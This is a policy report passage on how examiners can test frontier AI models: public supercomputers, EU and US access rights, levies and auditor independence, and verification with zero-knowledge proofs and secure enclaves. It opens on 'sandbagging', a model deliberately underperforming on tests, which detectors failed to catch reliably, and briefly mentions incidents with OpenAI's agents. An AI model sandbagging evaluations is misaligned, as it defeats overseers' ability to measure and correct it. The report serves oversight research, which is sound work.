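Publicly owned computers would help AISI with some of its hardest work, such as detecting "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly in a test. At the Isambard summit, AISI's Sid Black was due to present an evaluation of ten detection methods. None was reliable, and the more effective ones needed deep access to the model, which outside examiners often lack.

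Developers have good reason to hesitate before putting their models on a public computer such as Isambard-AI. Anyone who copied a model's file could run it indefinitely without safeguards, and Isambard-AI had more than 4,000 users in its first year. As a national research resource, it operates only at Official, the lowest British government security level, below Secret and Top Secret, according to *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024). McIntosh-Smith and colleagues planned for state-sponsored hackers and corporate spies, but a developer might still reasonably want a machine with fewer users.

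A government could keep closed weights on a small, isolated computer at a higher security level and leave the national machine for open-weight models, because 28 chips have enough memory to hold a trillion-parameter model. At Isambard-AI's average lifetime cost of £55,000 per chip, 28 chips would cost about £1.5 million. Guards, a secure building and specialist staff would add to that, and a test with many long runs would need several hundred chips to finish quickly.

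The developer would also have to help with the software. Google, for example, runs its models mostly on its own TPUs and would have to adapt them to Nvidia's chips. The examiner would then need to confirm that the adapted copy behaves like the product on sale. If secure hardware becomes good enough, it could reassure the developer that nobody can copy the model file.

### The European and American programmes

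Britain seems unusual in reserving public computing for an examiner. Davies and Vipra, who interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in several countries, found that most public compute programmes mainly serve researchers.

The EU's programme is larger than Britain's. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU and European states, has been adding "AI factories" to its network of public supercomputers since 2024 and had chosen 19 sites by October 2025. The factories offer computing time, training and technical help, mainly to start-ups, small firms and researchers. One planned in Galicia, Spain, has a budget of $97 million and will specialise in health, according to CNAS. The rules that created the factories don't appear to set aside any computing time for the EU AI Office, although the office may have to examine open-weight models from developers worldwide.

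The EU also plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, about 18 times as many as Isambard-AI, so that European companies can train very large models. Private investors would pay for much of the construction, so examiners might again have to ask a company with a stake in the result for computing time. The EU could solve this cheaply by writing into the contracts, before construction, that a small share of each gigafactory is reserved for examiners, such as 1%, or about 1,000 chips.

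In the United States, the National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It gives academics time on government supercomputers, along with credits and services that companies donate. Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first donors. An examiner using the donated resources could therefore end up relying on a company it examines.

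NAIRR's first call for projects favoured research on safe and trustworthy AI, including ways to test models, which made it the closest American equivalent to AISI's track. But favouring a topic in one call doesn't give examiners a lasting right to use the computers, and the call was for researchers, not for the government's own testing centre.

California's CalCompute is still mostly a plan. SB 53, a September 2025 state law that also requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, created a group to design a public cloud, preferably at the University of California. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, though this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Under the law, CalCompute is meant to support safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI and to widen access to computing. The law doesn't reserve computing time for examiners, but that use would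 fit CalCompute's purpose, and the group could recommend it.

### One country's chip makers

Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the public infrastructure projects in CNAS's index. CNAS concludes that governments that build national data centres to avoid relying on American cloud providers mostly exchange one American supplier for another. This dependence is a serious problem for technological sovereignty but a smaller one for examiners, who need little from Nvidia once the chips are installed.

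Britain has also bought from other makers. Dawn used Intel chips, and Cambridge's newer machine, Zenith, uses AMD chips, according to the University of Cambridge. For its next large machine, DSIT plans to combine established hardware with new kinds of inference chip. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) sets aside £400 million of the £750 million budget for the specialised hardware. An examiner would have to adapt its software to each type of chip, which takes engineers it may not have.

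All three established makers are American, so buying from several protects Britain against a shortage or price rise at one company, but not against an order from the US government. The British government accepts that risk. A minister told Parliament in June 2026 that the government chooses suppliers on value, security and performance, not nationality (UK Parliament, 2026).

### Ageing machines

Dawn became fully operational in July 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cambridge University Hospitals reports that Zenith had replaced it by June 2026, though DSIT still listed Dawn as part of AIRR that July. Isambard-AI should last longer, but it had the same number of chips in April 2026 as at its launch. The first phase of DSIT's next machine is not due until early 2028.

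Old chips can still run new models if they have enough memory, and a test that takes twice as long on them may still be worth doing. Growth in the tests is a bigger threat than aging chips. If the tests keep needing 3.4 to 5.9 times as many tokens each year, the successor to the week-long suite would take between 2.5% and 13% of a year's computing time on Isambard-AI after three years, up from 0.06% now, unless models or software become more efficient. A reserved share that is generous today could be too small well before the machine is retired. It would be better to base AISI's share on the tests it has to run than to fix it as a number of chips.

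### Competition from industry

Every call for time on Isambard-AI so far has attracted more demand than the machine could meet. Sovereign AI, the government unit that backs British AI companies, reports in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that start-ups submitted more than 200 applications in three months. They requested over 67 million chip-hours in total, about 40% more than the machine supplies in a year. The government responded by doubling the computing available to start-ups.

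AISI's separate track protects it from this competition as long as ministers keep to the arrangement. But in the same paragraph of the roadmap, the government promises a track to Sovereign AI, and one department has to satisfy both. The roadmap also lists, among Sovereign AI's early achievements, a partnership with Anthropic intended to secure a British "stake" in advanced AI. The department that supplies AISI's computer therefore wants good relations with a company AISI examines.

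The conflict may worsen. By September 2026, the guidance for AIRR's cloud vouchers named the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, not DSIT, as the department in charge. If AISI moves there too, the minister responsible for testing AI companies will also be responsible for attracting their investment. Parliament could reduce the pressure by setting AISI's share in law, or by requiring ministers to publicly explain any cut.

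### What a public machine costs

Spread over five to six years, Isambard-AI's £300 million cost comes to £50–60 million a year, nearly as much as the £66 million a year that AISI lists as its whole budget. No examiner could justify a machine like this for its own use alone. But if the machine is always busy, each chip-hour costs only £1.05–1.26, so using 500 chips for two weeks costs about £190,000.

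An examiner with its own 500 chips would pay about £5 million a year at the same cost per chip, close to the $5.7 million that IFP's "equipped" American centre would spend on computing. It could run 26 two-week tests a year on them. If it ran only five, renting would probably be cheaper, and the extra cost of owning would pay for the certainty of having chips when it needs them.

A reserved share of a large machine is better value than either, because scientists can use the chips whenever the examiner doesn't.

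## Legal rights of access and who pays for examination

To test a closed model, an examiner needs either the developer's agreement or a legal right to demand access. The two can work the same way for years, because most developers cooperate most of the time. But a developer that has only made a voluntary agreement can refuse access and still release its model on schedule. If the examiner has an enforceable right, a public authority can fine a developer that refuses or take its model off the market.

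A right of access is of little use to an examiner that can't afford to exercise it. Whoever funds the examination, whether taxpayers, developers or someone else, may gain influence over the examiner.

### Voluntary agreements in the United States

Under CAISI's first voluntary agreements, made in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic let the centre test their major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading developer.

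In May 2026, the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST announced at the same time that it had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. The agreements allow tests in classified facilities, and staff from other agencies can take part. Meta was not among the companies in the announcement.

Because no statute backs the agreements, a developer can decline to sign. Depending on the terms, a developer that has signed may still be able to withhold a particular model, its chain of thought or the version without safeguards. NIST's announcement mentions no penalty for declining or withholding.

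Refusing the government can still harm a developer. The Commerce Department has imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, so developers have good reason to stay on good terms with its officials. This gives the centre better access than its legal position suggests, but how consistent the pressure is depends on the officials who apply it.

The 30 days of early access in the president's June order are voluntary too. According to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), they apply to a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. The Congressional Research Service says the government could miss a dangerous model if its developer doesn't take part, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short.

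The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do long-term technical work for the government. Their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they don't depend on developers for income. The proposal would make the assessments more credible, but a developer could still keep its model out of the scheme.

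On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a further voluntary accord with Elon Musk, OpenAI's president, Nvidia's chief executive and the leaders of Anthropic, Google and Meta. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company is to have an "independent external auditor" check its internal controls and a board committee read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

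### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

The EU's procedure starts from a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 92*, an official copy of that part of the AI Act, gives the outline, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added most of the practical detail in July. An evaluation can go through these steps:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
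2. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk across the EU, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. In either case it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
3. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's own tests and safeguards. This step is optional.
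4. The Commission decides whether to use its own staff or appoint independent experts.
5. The Commission requests access. It must give its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.
6. The developer provides access by the deadline, or the Commission can begin proceedings to fine it.

The Commission may request access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including access beyond what the developer's own employees have. It can set a minimum speed for the model's answers and the number of requests the developer must handle. It can also order the developer to switch off any logs that would record the tests, where this is necessary to keep the tests confidential.

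These last two powers address problems that an ordinary API customer can't solve by paying more. The 20 week-long tasks priced earlier would take 69 days at 2 million tokens a minute, and the developer might read the questions as they arrived. Under the regulation, the Commission could demand 20 times that speed and require the developer to stop logging. It would still have to trust that logging was off, unless it ran the weights on a computer outside the developer's control. Neither text has a rule about who pays for the computing.

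Experts must also pass an independence test, in which the Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. The Commission can recruit experts through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The developer may object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

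### What follows a refusal

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing access, but the official text, the European Commission's *Article 101*, applies 3% to that too.

Fining a developer takes time, because the Commission must first send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the developer can then challenge the decision in court. The developer may be selling the model in the meantime. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures even before it opens proceedings, including a block on putting the model on the market. It can do this if the model risks serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and there is initial evidence of an infringement.

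The right of access under Article 92 of the EU AI Act is weaker for unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that Article 92 doesn't yet apply to a model it is still working on, and the courts have not settled the point. AISI and CAISI can't compel developers to give them access, but they have tested many models before release, so for now they may see a new model earlier than an examiner with a legal right to it.

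### The first four months of enforcement

The unit that would carry out evaluations had 36 staff when the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites the European think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Christoph adds that few outside experts are qualified to help.

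The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests, which would give the unit about one person for each company. Mills dates the letters to 1 September, but Mätzler's date is probably the better one because his law firm represents developers that deal with the office. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

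In September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

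So far the Commission has publicly used only its power to ask questions. Three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market bans. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for compute use and test results.

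Four months is too short to conclude that the power has no practical effect. The Commission acted similarly under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, but issued no fines in the first year, as Christoph recalls. A developer's first refusal would be a better test of the AI Office's strength than the number of letters it has sent.

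### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed. In May 2026, Meta was the most prominent developer that had not.

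Under the Code's safety chapter, developers should bring in qualified outside evaluators before releasing a model with systemic risk. A developer can skip this step if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none.

Evaluation teams should have enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs. They should also have suitable access to the model and enough time (the Code's example is at least 20 business days). After release, the developer should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's chains of thought. The developer also promises not to retaliate against these evaluators for their findings or train on their tests without permission.

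These are better terms than METR or the Hugging Face investigators could count on. But the Code describes the computing budget only as "adequate" and sets no number of tokens. A developer might sincerely consider 2.5 million tokens per task adequate, although AISI's cyber tests showed that such a cap leads testers to badly underestimate the best models' capabilities.

The time limit is easier to check. Twenty business days is 28 days on the calendar, or 40,320 minutes. To get through the 200 billion tokens of the week-long suite in that time, an evaluator would need:

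200 billion ÷ 40,320 ≈ 5 million tokens a minute

OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators eight times that speed from the start, so 20 days can be enough for several rounds of even the longest tests if the developer provides ample compute. At 1 million tokens a minute, the evaluator will finish only a fifth of the suite in that time. The Code would be much stronger if it tied the amount of compute to the length of the tasks.

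The developer also chooses the evaluator. This separates the Code from Article 92, under which the Commission makes the choice.

### American bills

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from February of that year, would have given CAISI a legal basis but no right of access to models. The centre would have assessed AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". A commerce secretary could no longer have abolished the centre at will, but developers could still have refused it access.

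The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill to write the centre into law, cleared its committee a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would provide $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and limit how many specially recruited technical experts the centre may hire. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient", according to Roll Call, but withdrew his amendments to raise it and to lift the limit on experts.

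Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have written a broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). FedScoop reports that it would give the centre $100 million a year for three years to evaluate AI systems and write voluntary guidelines. It also provides for licensed auditors. Licensing lets the government bar careless auditors, but developers may still choose the most lenient licence holder. In exchange for federal rules, the draft would override many state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's criticism that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

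Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed stronger enforcement in September. Mills reports that their bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a developer that refused to comply for a year would owe about $91 million for a single violation. That could ruin a small company, but it is less than a sixth of the maximum European fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

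Any of these bills that hasn't become law by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress with a Democratic majority in both chambers. As the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, Maria Cantwell is likely to chair it. She proposed continuous government testing in October, eight months after co-sponsoring the Senate bill that relied on voluntary information. American law could soon change, but in December 2026 no federal statute gives an examiner a right to test a leading developer's model.

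### Taxpayers' money and developers' tokens

Taxes pay for AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office. A developer can't cut off this money, but politicians can, and they usually have a chance to do so every year. Even a law that names a sum doesn't guarantee the money. When Congress "authorises" $20 million a year, it permits that much spending, then decides separately how much to provide.

Developers can also supply the compute for a test, as the Code of Practice expects. This is a sensible way to pay for tokens, because the developer's own cost would normally be lower than the price it charges. Even the full price of the test discussed earlier, about $261,000, is trivial compared with the cost of training the model.

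Whether a developer can stop supplying computing makes a large difference to an examiner's independence. Companies give METR free tokens voluntarily, and each can stop after a report it dislikes. Under Article 92, a developer that cut off access in the middle of an evaluation would risk a fine. An examiner can therefore use a developer's computing and stay fairly independent, as long as a law fixes the terms.

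Free tokens don't cover salaries, though. An examiner that wants to avoid relying on annual budgets or favours from developers needs another source of income, such as a levy, a charge that every company in the industry must pay by law.

### Levies on platforms and banks

The EU already charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them mainly according to how many people in the EU use each service. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year:

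Maximum fee = 0.0005 × net income

A company with a profit of €20 billion pays at most €10 million. Meta's first fee was about €11 million, out of roughly €45 million for the whole industry.

A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this was unfair to profitable platforms. A similar limit would work badly for AI, because developers can lose billions while building the models that most need examination. Under such a limit, OpenAI might have paid nothing in the years it grew fastest.

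Meta and TikTok also took the Commission to court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the first fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected this. Similarly, a challenge by Citadel Securities overturned the funding plan for the stock market's audit trail. Companies under supervision can sue over a levy, and an examiner can lose funding because of a drafting error even if nobody disputes its findings.

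The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks in the United States and gets almost all of its income from fees they pay. The fees rise with a bank's assets, and weak banks can pay up to double because they need closer attention. The OCC doesn't need annual funding from Congress, and a bank can't withhold its fee to punish a bad report.

But an American bank can change its regulator by changing its charter, and this once gave the largest banks considerable power. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), also funded by fees, examined savings banks until 2011. Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, left the OCC for the OTS in 2007. Washington Mutual supplied 12–15% of the OTS's revenue. A Senate investigation later found that OTS examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual in five years, but the agency had done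 little to make the bank correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the OTS.

The fees were one reason for this failure, but the agency's leaders also believed in light regulation and resisted help from another regulator. The case still closely fits Emerson's account of dependence, because the OTS needed its biggest payer and that payer could go elsewhere.

### A levy on AI developers

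Suppose the United States decided to pay for IFP's "equipped" examination centre, at $84 million a year, through a levy on the five developers in Epoch's estimates. If it charged them in proportion to the compute they use, the rate would be:

$84 million ÷ 6.13 million H100-equivalents ≈ $13.70 each

| Developer | Compute (million H100-equivalents) | Yearly levy | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
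| OpenAI | 1.74 | $23.8 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | $21.7 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | $16.3 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | $13.7 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | $8.5 million | 10% |

None of these companies would have trouble paying, but the examiner would depend on only five payers, and four of them would each supply a larger share of its funding than Washington Mutual did of its regulator's. A developer couldn't refuse to pay, but it could lobby Congress to cut the rate or threaten to move work abroad.

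The government could weaken that hold by having the Treasury collect the levy, fix the examiner's budget for five years at a time, and make up any shortfall from taxes. The examiner would then lose nothing if a company's bill fell. The government should also stop developers from choosing their examiner, because that choice made the OTS's position so weak.

A charge on compute would need reliable measurements. Epoch's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.01 to 2.55 million H100-equivalents, so at the same rate its bill could be between $14 million and $35 million. Cloud providers' records could narrow this range, but Google would be reporting its own use. A charge on revenue would be simpler because accountants already audit listed companies' revenue. However, it would miss a developer that had trained a powerful model but not yet sold it, and Google and Meta would have to separate their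 AI revenue from the rest.

### Private auditors and their clients

A levy could also pay private auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a large group of these auditors, commercial and non-profit, to do most of the examining. They doubt that governments alone will have the expertise, capacity and speed to keep up. CAISSI's $15 million and the AI Office's 36 staff are some evidence for that view. Brundage and colleagues also point out that companies already show their secrets to financial auditors and possible buyers under strict terms, so confidentiality need not rule out a deep audit.

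An auditor chosen and paid by its client has a reason to please that client. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million the year before. More than half of this was for work other than the audit, and Andersen would have risked losing all of it by reporting honestly.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested the objection in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers and the state regulator changed the rules. The regulator assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. In the second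 year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the central fund alone. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an AI model. Still, it is strong evidence that auditors can report much more honestly when their clients no longer pick and pay them.

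To address the conflict, Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise contracts so that a company can't shop for a favourable auditor, and require a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the system and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards.

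Their model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse. The board inspects accounting firms and is funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers, but companies still pay their own auditors. The board's legal status doesn't guarantee its survival. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), although the Senate dropped that part.

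A public body could apply more of the Gujarat arrangement to AI examination by assigning accredited auditors to developers, paying the auditors from a levy and repeating a sample of their tests. Repeating AISI's cyber suite would cost at most about $21,300 in tokens, so checking one audit in ten would be affordable. The auditors would also need a legal right of access, because without one a developer could reject the auditor it was assigned.

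There may be too few auditors for random assignment to work. Only a handful of groups have tested unreleased models in depth, and most of them have ties to developers. Under the EU's independence test, the Commission would have to weigh Apollo Research's contracts with developers from the past year and might count tokens donated to METR as shared resources. Neither the contracts nor the tokens would automatically disqualify an expert. But applying the test strictly could exclude the people with the most practice, while applying it loosely would mean sending a developer's recent contractor to examine that developer. Steady public funding would make this choice easier over time, because new groups could learn the work without taking developers' money.

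## Checking claims with cryptography and secure hardware

An examiner that relies on a developer's computers usually has to trust their output. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, read transcripts that OpenAI supplied, using a model that OpenAI ran. With cryptography and secure hardware, the developer or its cloud provider can do the computing while the examiner gets evidence that it can check without trusting either of them.

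Each method starts with a commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and in practice nobody can find two files that produce the same string. A developer can therefore commit to a model by publishing the hash of its weights. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can't later pass off other weights as the same model.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open | What the examiner must trust |
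|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights get this score on these questions | Whether the test is any good, and whether customers get the same model | The mathematics and the software that applies it |
| Secure enclave | This test program, run on these weights, gave this result | Whether the test is any good, and whether customers get the same model | The chip maker, and whoever can physically reach the chip |
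| Replay of training segments | The sampled steps match the developer's log | Steps that nobody sampled, and training missing from the log | A computer that the examiner controls or shares |

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. Here the statement might be that the weights behind a certain hash score 71% on a certain test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a general system for such proofs. It works in four steps:

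1. The developer converts the model into a long list of equations that describe its operations.
2. It runs the model on the test questions and records the answers.
3. For each answer, it produces a proof that the committed weights lead to that answer through those equations.
4. It publishes the proofs together with the score.

The examiner can check a proof without redoing the calculation because of a property of polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points. Roughly speaking, the developer encodes its calculation as a polynomial and has to give the value at a point chosen at random. A false calculation gives a different polynomial, so it passes only if the random point is one of the few where the two agree:

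Chance that a false claim passes ≤ d ÷ number of possible points

With a degree of one million and 10^77 possible points, that chance is at most 10^-71.

South and colleagues assumed a public test, which a developer could have trained its model on. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its model's weights before the examiner chooses the questions. The developer still sees the questions and could train its next model on them, but it can't change the model under examination.

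Proofs work best for checking that reported outputs are real. In the fairwashing experiment described earlier, a probe with access to hidden layers detected swapped answers only moderately well. A developer that had to prove each answer could not swap any. The same method can prove how much a model's results differ between two groups without revealing the model's weights to the examiner.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extends the idea to training data. The developer also proves that its weights came from training on a dataset it has cryptographically committed to. It can then prove facts about that dataset, such as whether it contains a particular copyrighted work. The demonstrations covered only image classifiers and simple recommender systems.

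Tests that need something outside the model are harder to verify. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) showed that no general zero-knowledge proof exists for calculations that depend on human judgement, a physical experiment or the web. Such a proof becomes possible if the outside source cryptographically signs each of its answers. For a test of hacking ability, the computer under attack would have to sign every response it sent to the agent. An examiner could arrange that on its own machine, but not on a website it doesn't control.

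### What a proof costs

Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one step of a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, and 2.69 seconds to check the proof. Proving is slow partly because AI chips are fast at short, imprecise numbers, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers that can be 256 bits long. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, and these can take up far more memory than the weights.

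Proving has since become much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects published performance figures. These come from different hardware and different kinds of proof, so only large differences between them are informative.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds |
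| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 0.26 seconds |
| A commercial system | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds |

In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as requiring too much computation to be practical. By November, the commercial system in the table was proving 53 tokens per second on one H100.

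Liang and colleagues timed the model's main operations separately rather than timing a complete proof, and they used a less precise copy of the weights. Based on their timings, one chip would need about 18 hours for a test of 500 questions with 512 tokens each, which is practical for a fairness check or a multiple-choice exam.

Proving the result of a capability test would take much more computation. One run of an AISI cyber test can use 50 million tokens, which would take one chip 148 days to prove at the speed Liang and colleagues measured, or 11 days at the commercial system's speed. The developer could split the work among many chips, and newer systems avoid proving the same text again each time the model rereads it. But the leading closed models are probably much larger than 31 billion parameters, and each test needs hundreds of runs.

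A developer can produce a proof with less computation by giving up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to all the values inside the model and then reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. But the developer has to reveal the weights along the path, and the examiner checks only a sample of the calculation.

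### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and uses a secret key it holds to sign a statement of exactly what software the enclave has loaded. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's public key.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run an examiner's test inside one:

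1. The enclave starts from published software and creates a new encryption key. The hardware signs a statement covering both.
2. The developer and the examiner each check the signature.
3. The developer encrypts its weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the examiner does the same with its test program and questions.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. The hardware signs a record that ties the result to the hashes of the weights, the program and the questions. The record goes into a public log.

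An enclave hides the examiner's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the examiner, so it protects the examiner's test better than the zero-knowledge designs do. An examiner could, in principle, also use an enclave to run a lie detector on a model's hidden layers. The developer would want strict limits on the enclave's output, because a malicious test program could leak weights disguised as results.

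Schnabl and colleagues tested their design with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on Amazon's enclaves, which had no AI chips. They compressed the weights to 4 bits each to make them fit and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model processed 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model cost $0.12 for the same number of tokens on an ordinary AI chip. At the enclave's speed and price, a cyber run of 50 million tokens would take more than 10 months and cost $2,900.

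Most of that overhead came from the lack of AI chips, and newer hardware has largely removed it. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Nvidia's enclaves slow an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of support for several linked chips as a limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes enclaves that span several chips and encrypt the traffic between them, so they can hold much larger models. For long capability tests, enclaves are now far more practical than zero-knowledge proofs.

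### Trusting the chip maker

An examiner that uses an enclave has to trust the chip maker instead of the developer. If the chip maker leaked the signing key or built in a back door, someone could sign a false result that looked valid. The chip maker may, like the developer, have a stake in the result, as Nvidia does through its investments in developers. If an examiner tested an Anthropic model on the Amazon system that Schnabl and colleagues used, Amazon would be the cloud provider, the maker of the enclave and one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

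Nvidia and Amazon would be taking an enormous risk if they forged a result, because they sell these enclaves to customers that need to keep secrets. Physical attacks are a more realistic worry. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that makers have moved towards enclaves that run fast but give up resistance to attackers with physical access to the hardware. A cloud company has that access to every chip in its data centres, as does a developer that owns its data centres, such as Google or Meta.

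Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break all of them. But each enclave would then hold the weights, and breaking any one would be enough to leak them. Inspectors could also examine the chips after the test. Yonadav Shavit, whose proposal for monitoring AI training relies on chips that keep accurate logs, argues that most physical attacks leave damage an inspector could find. Running the test on a government computer would avoid the problem, if the developer agreed to lend a copy of the weights.

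### Replaying parts of a training run

Proofs and enclaves can check a finished model's test results. Developers may also make claims about how they trained the model, such as that they left out data on dangerous viruses or stayed below a compute threshold. Zero-knowledge proofs of training exist, but for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters they take about a thousand times as long as the training step itself. Another method, which takes less computation, is to repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the training run.

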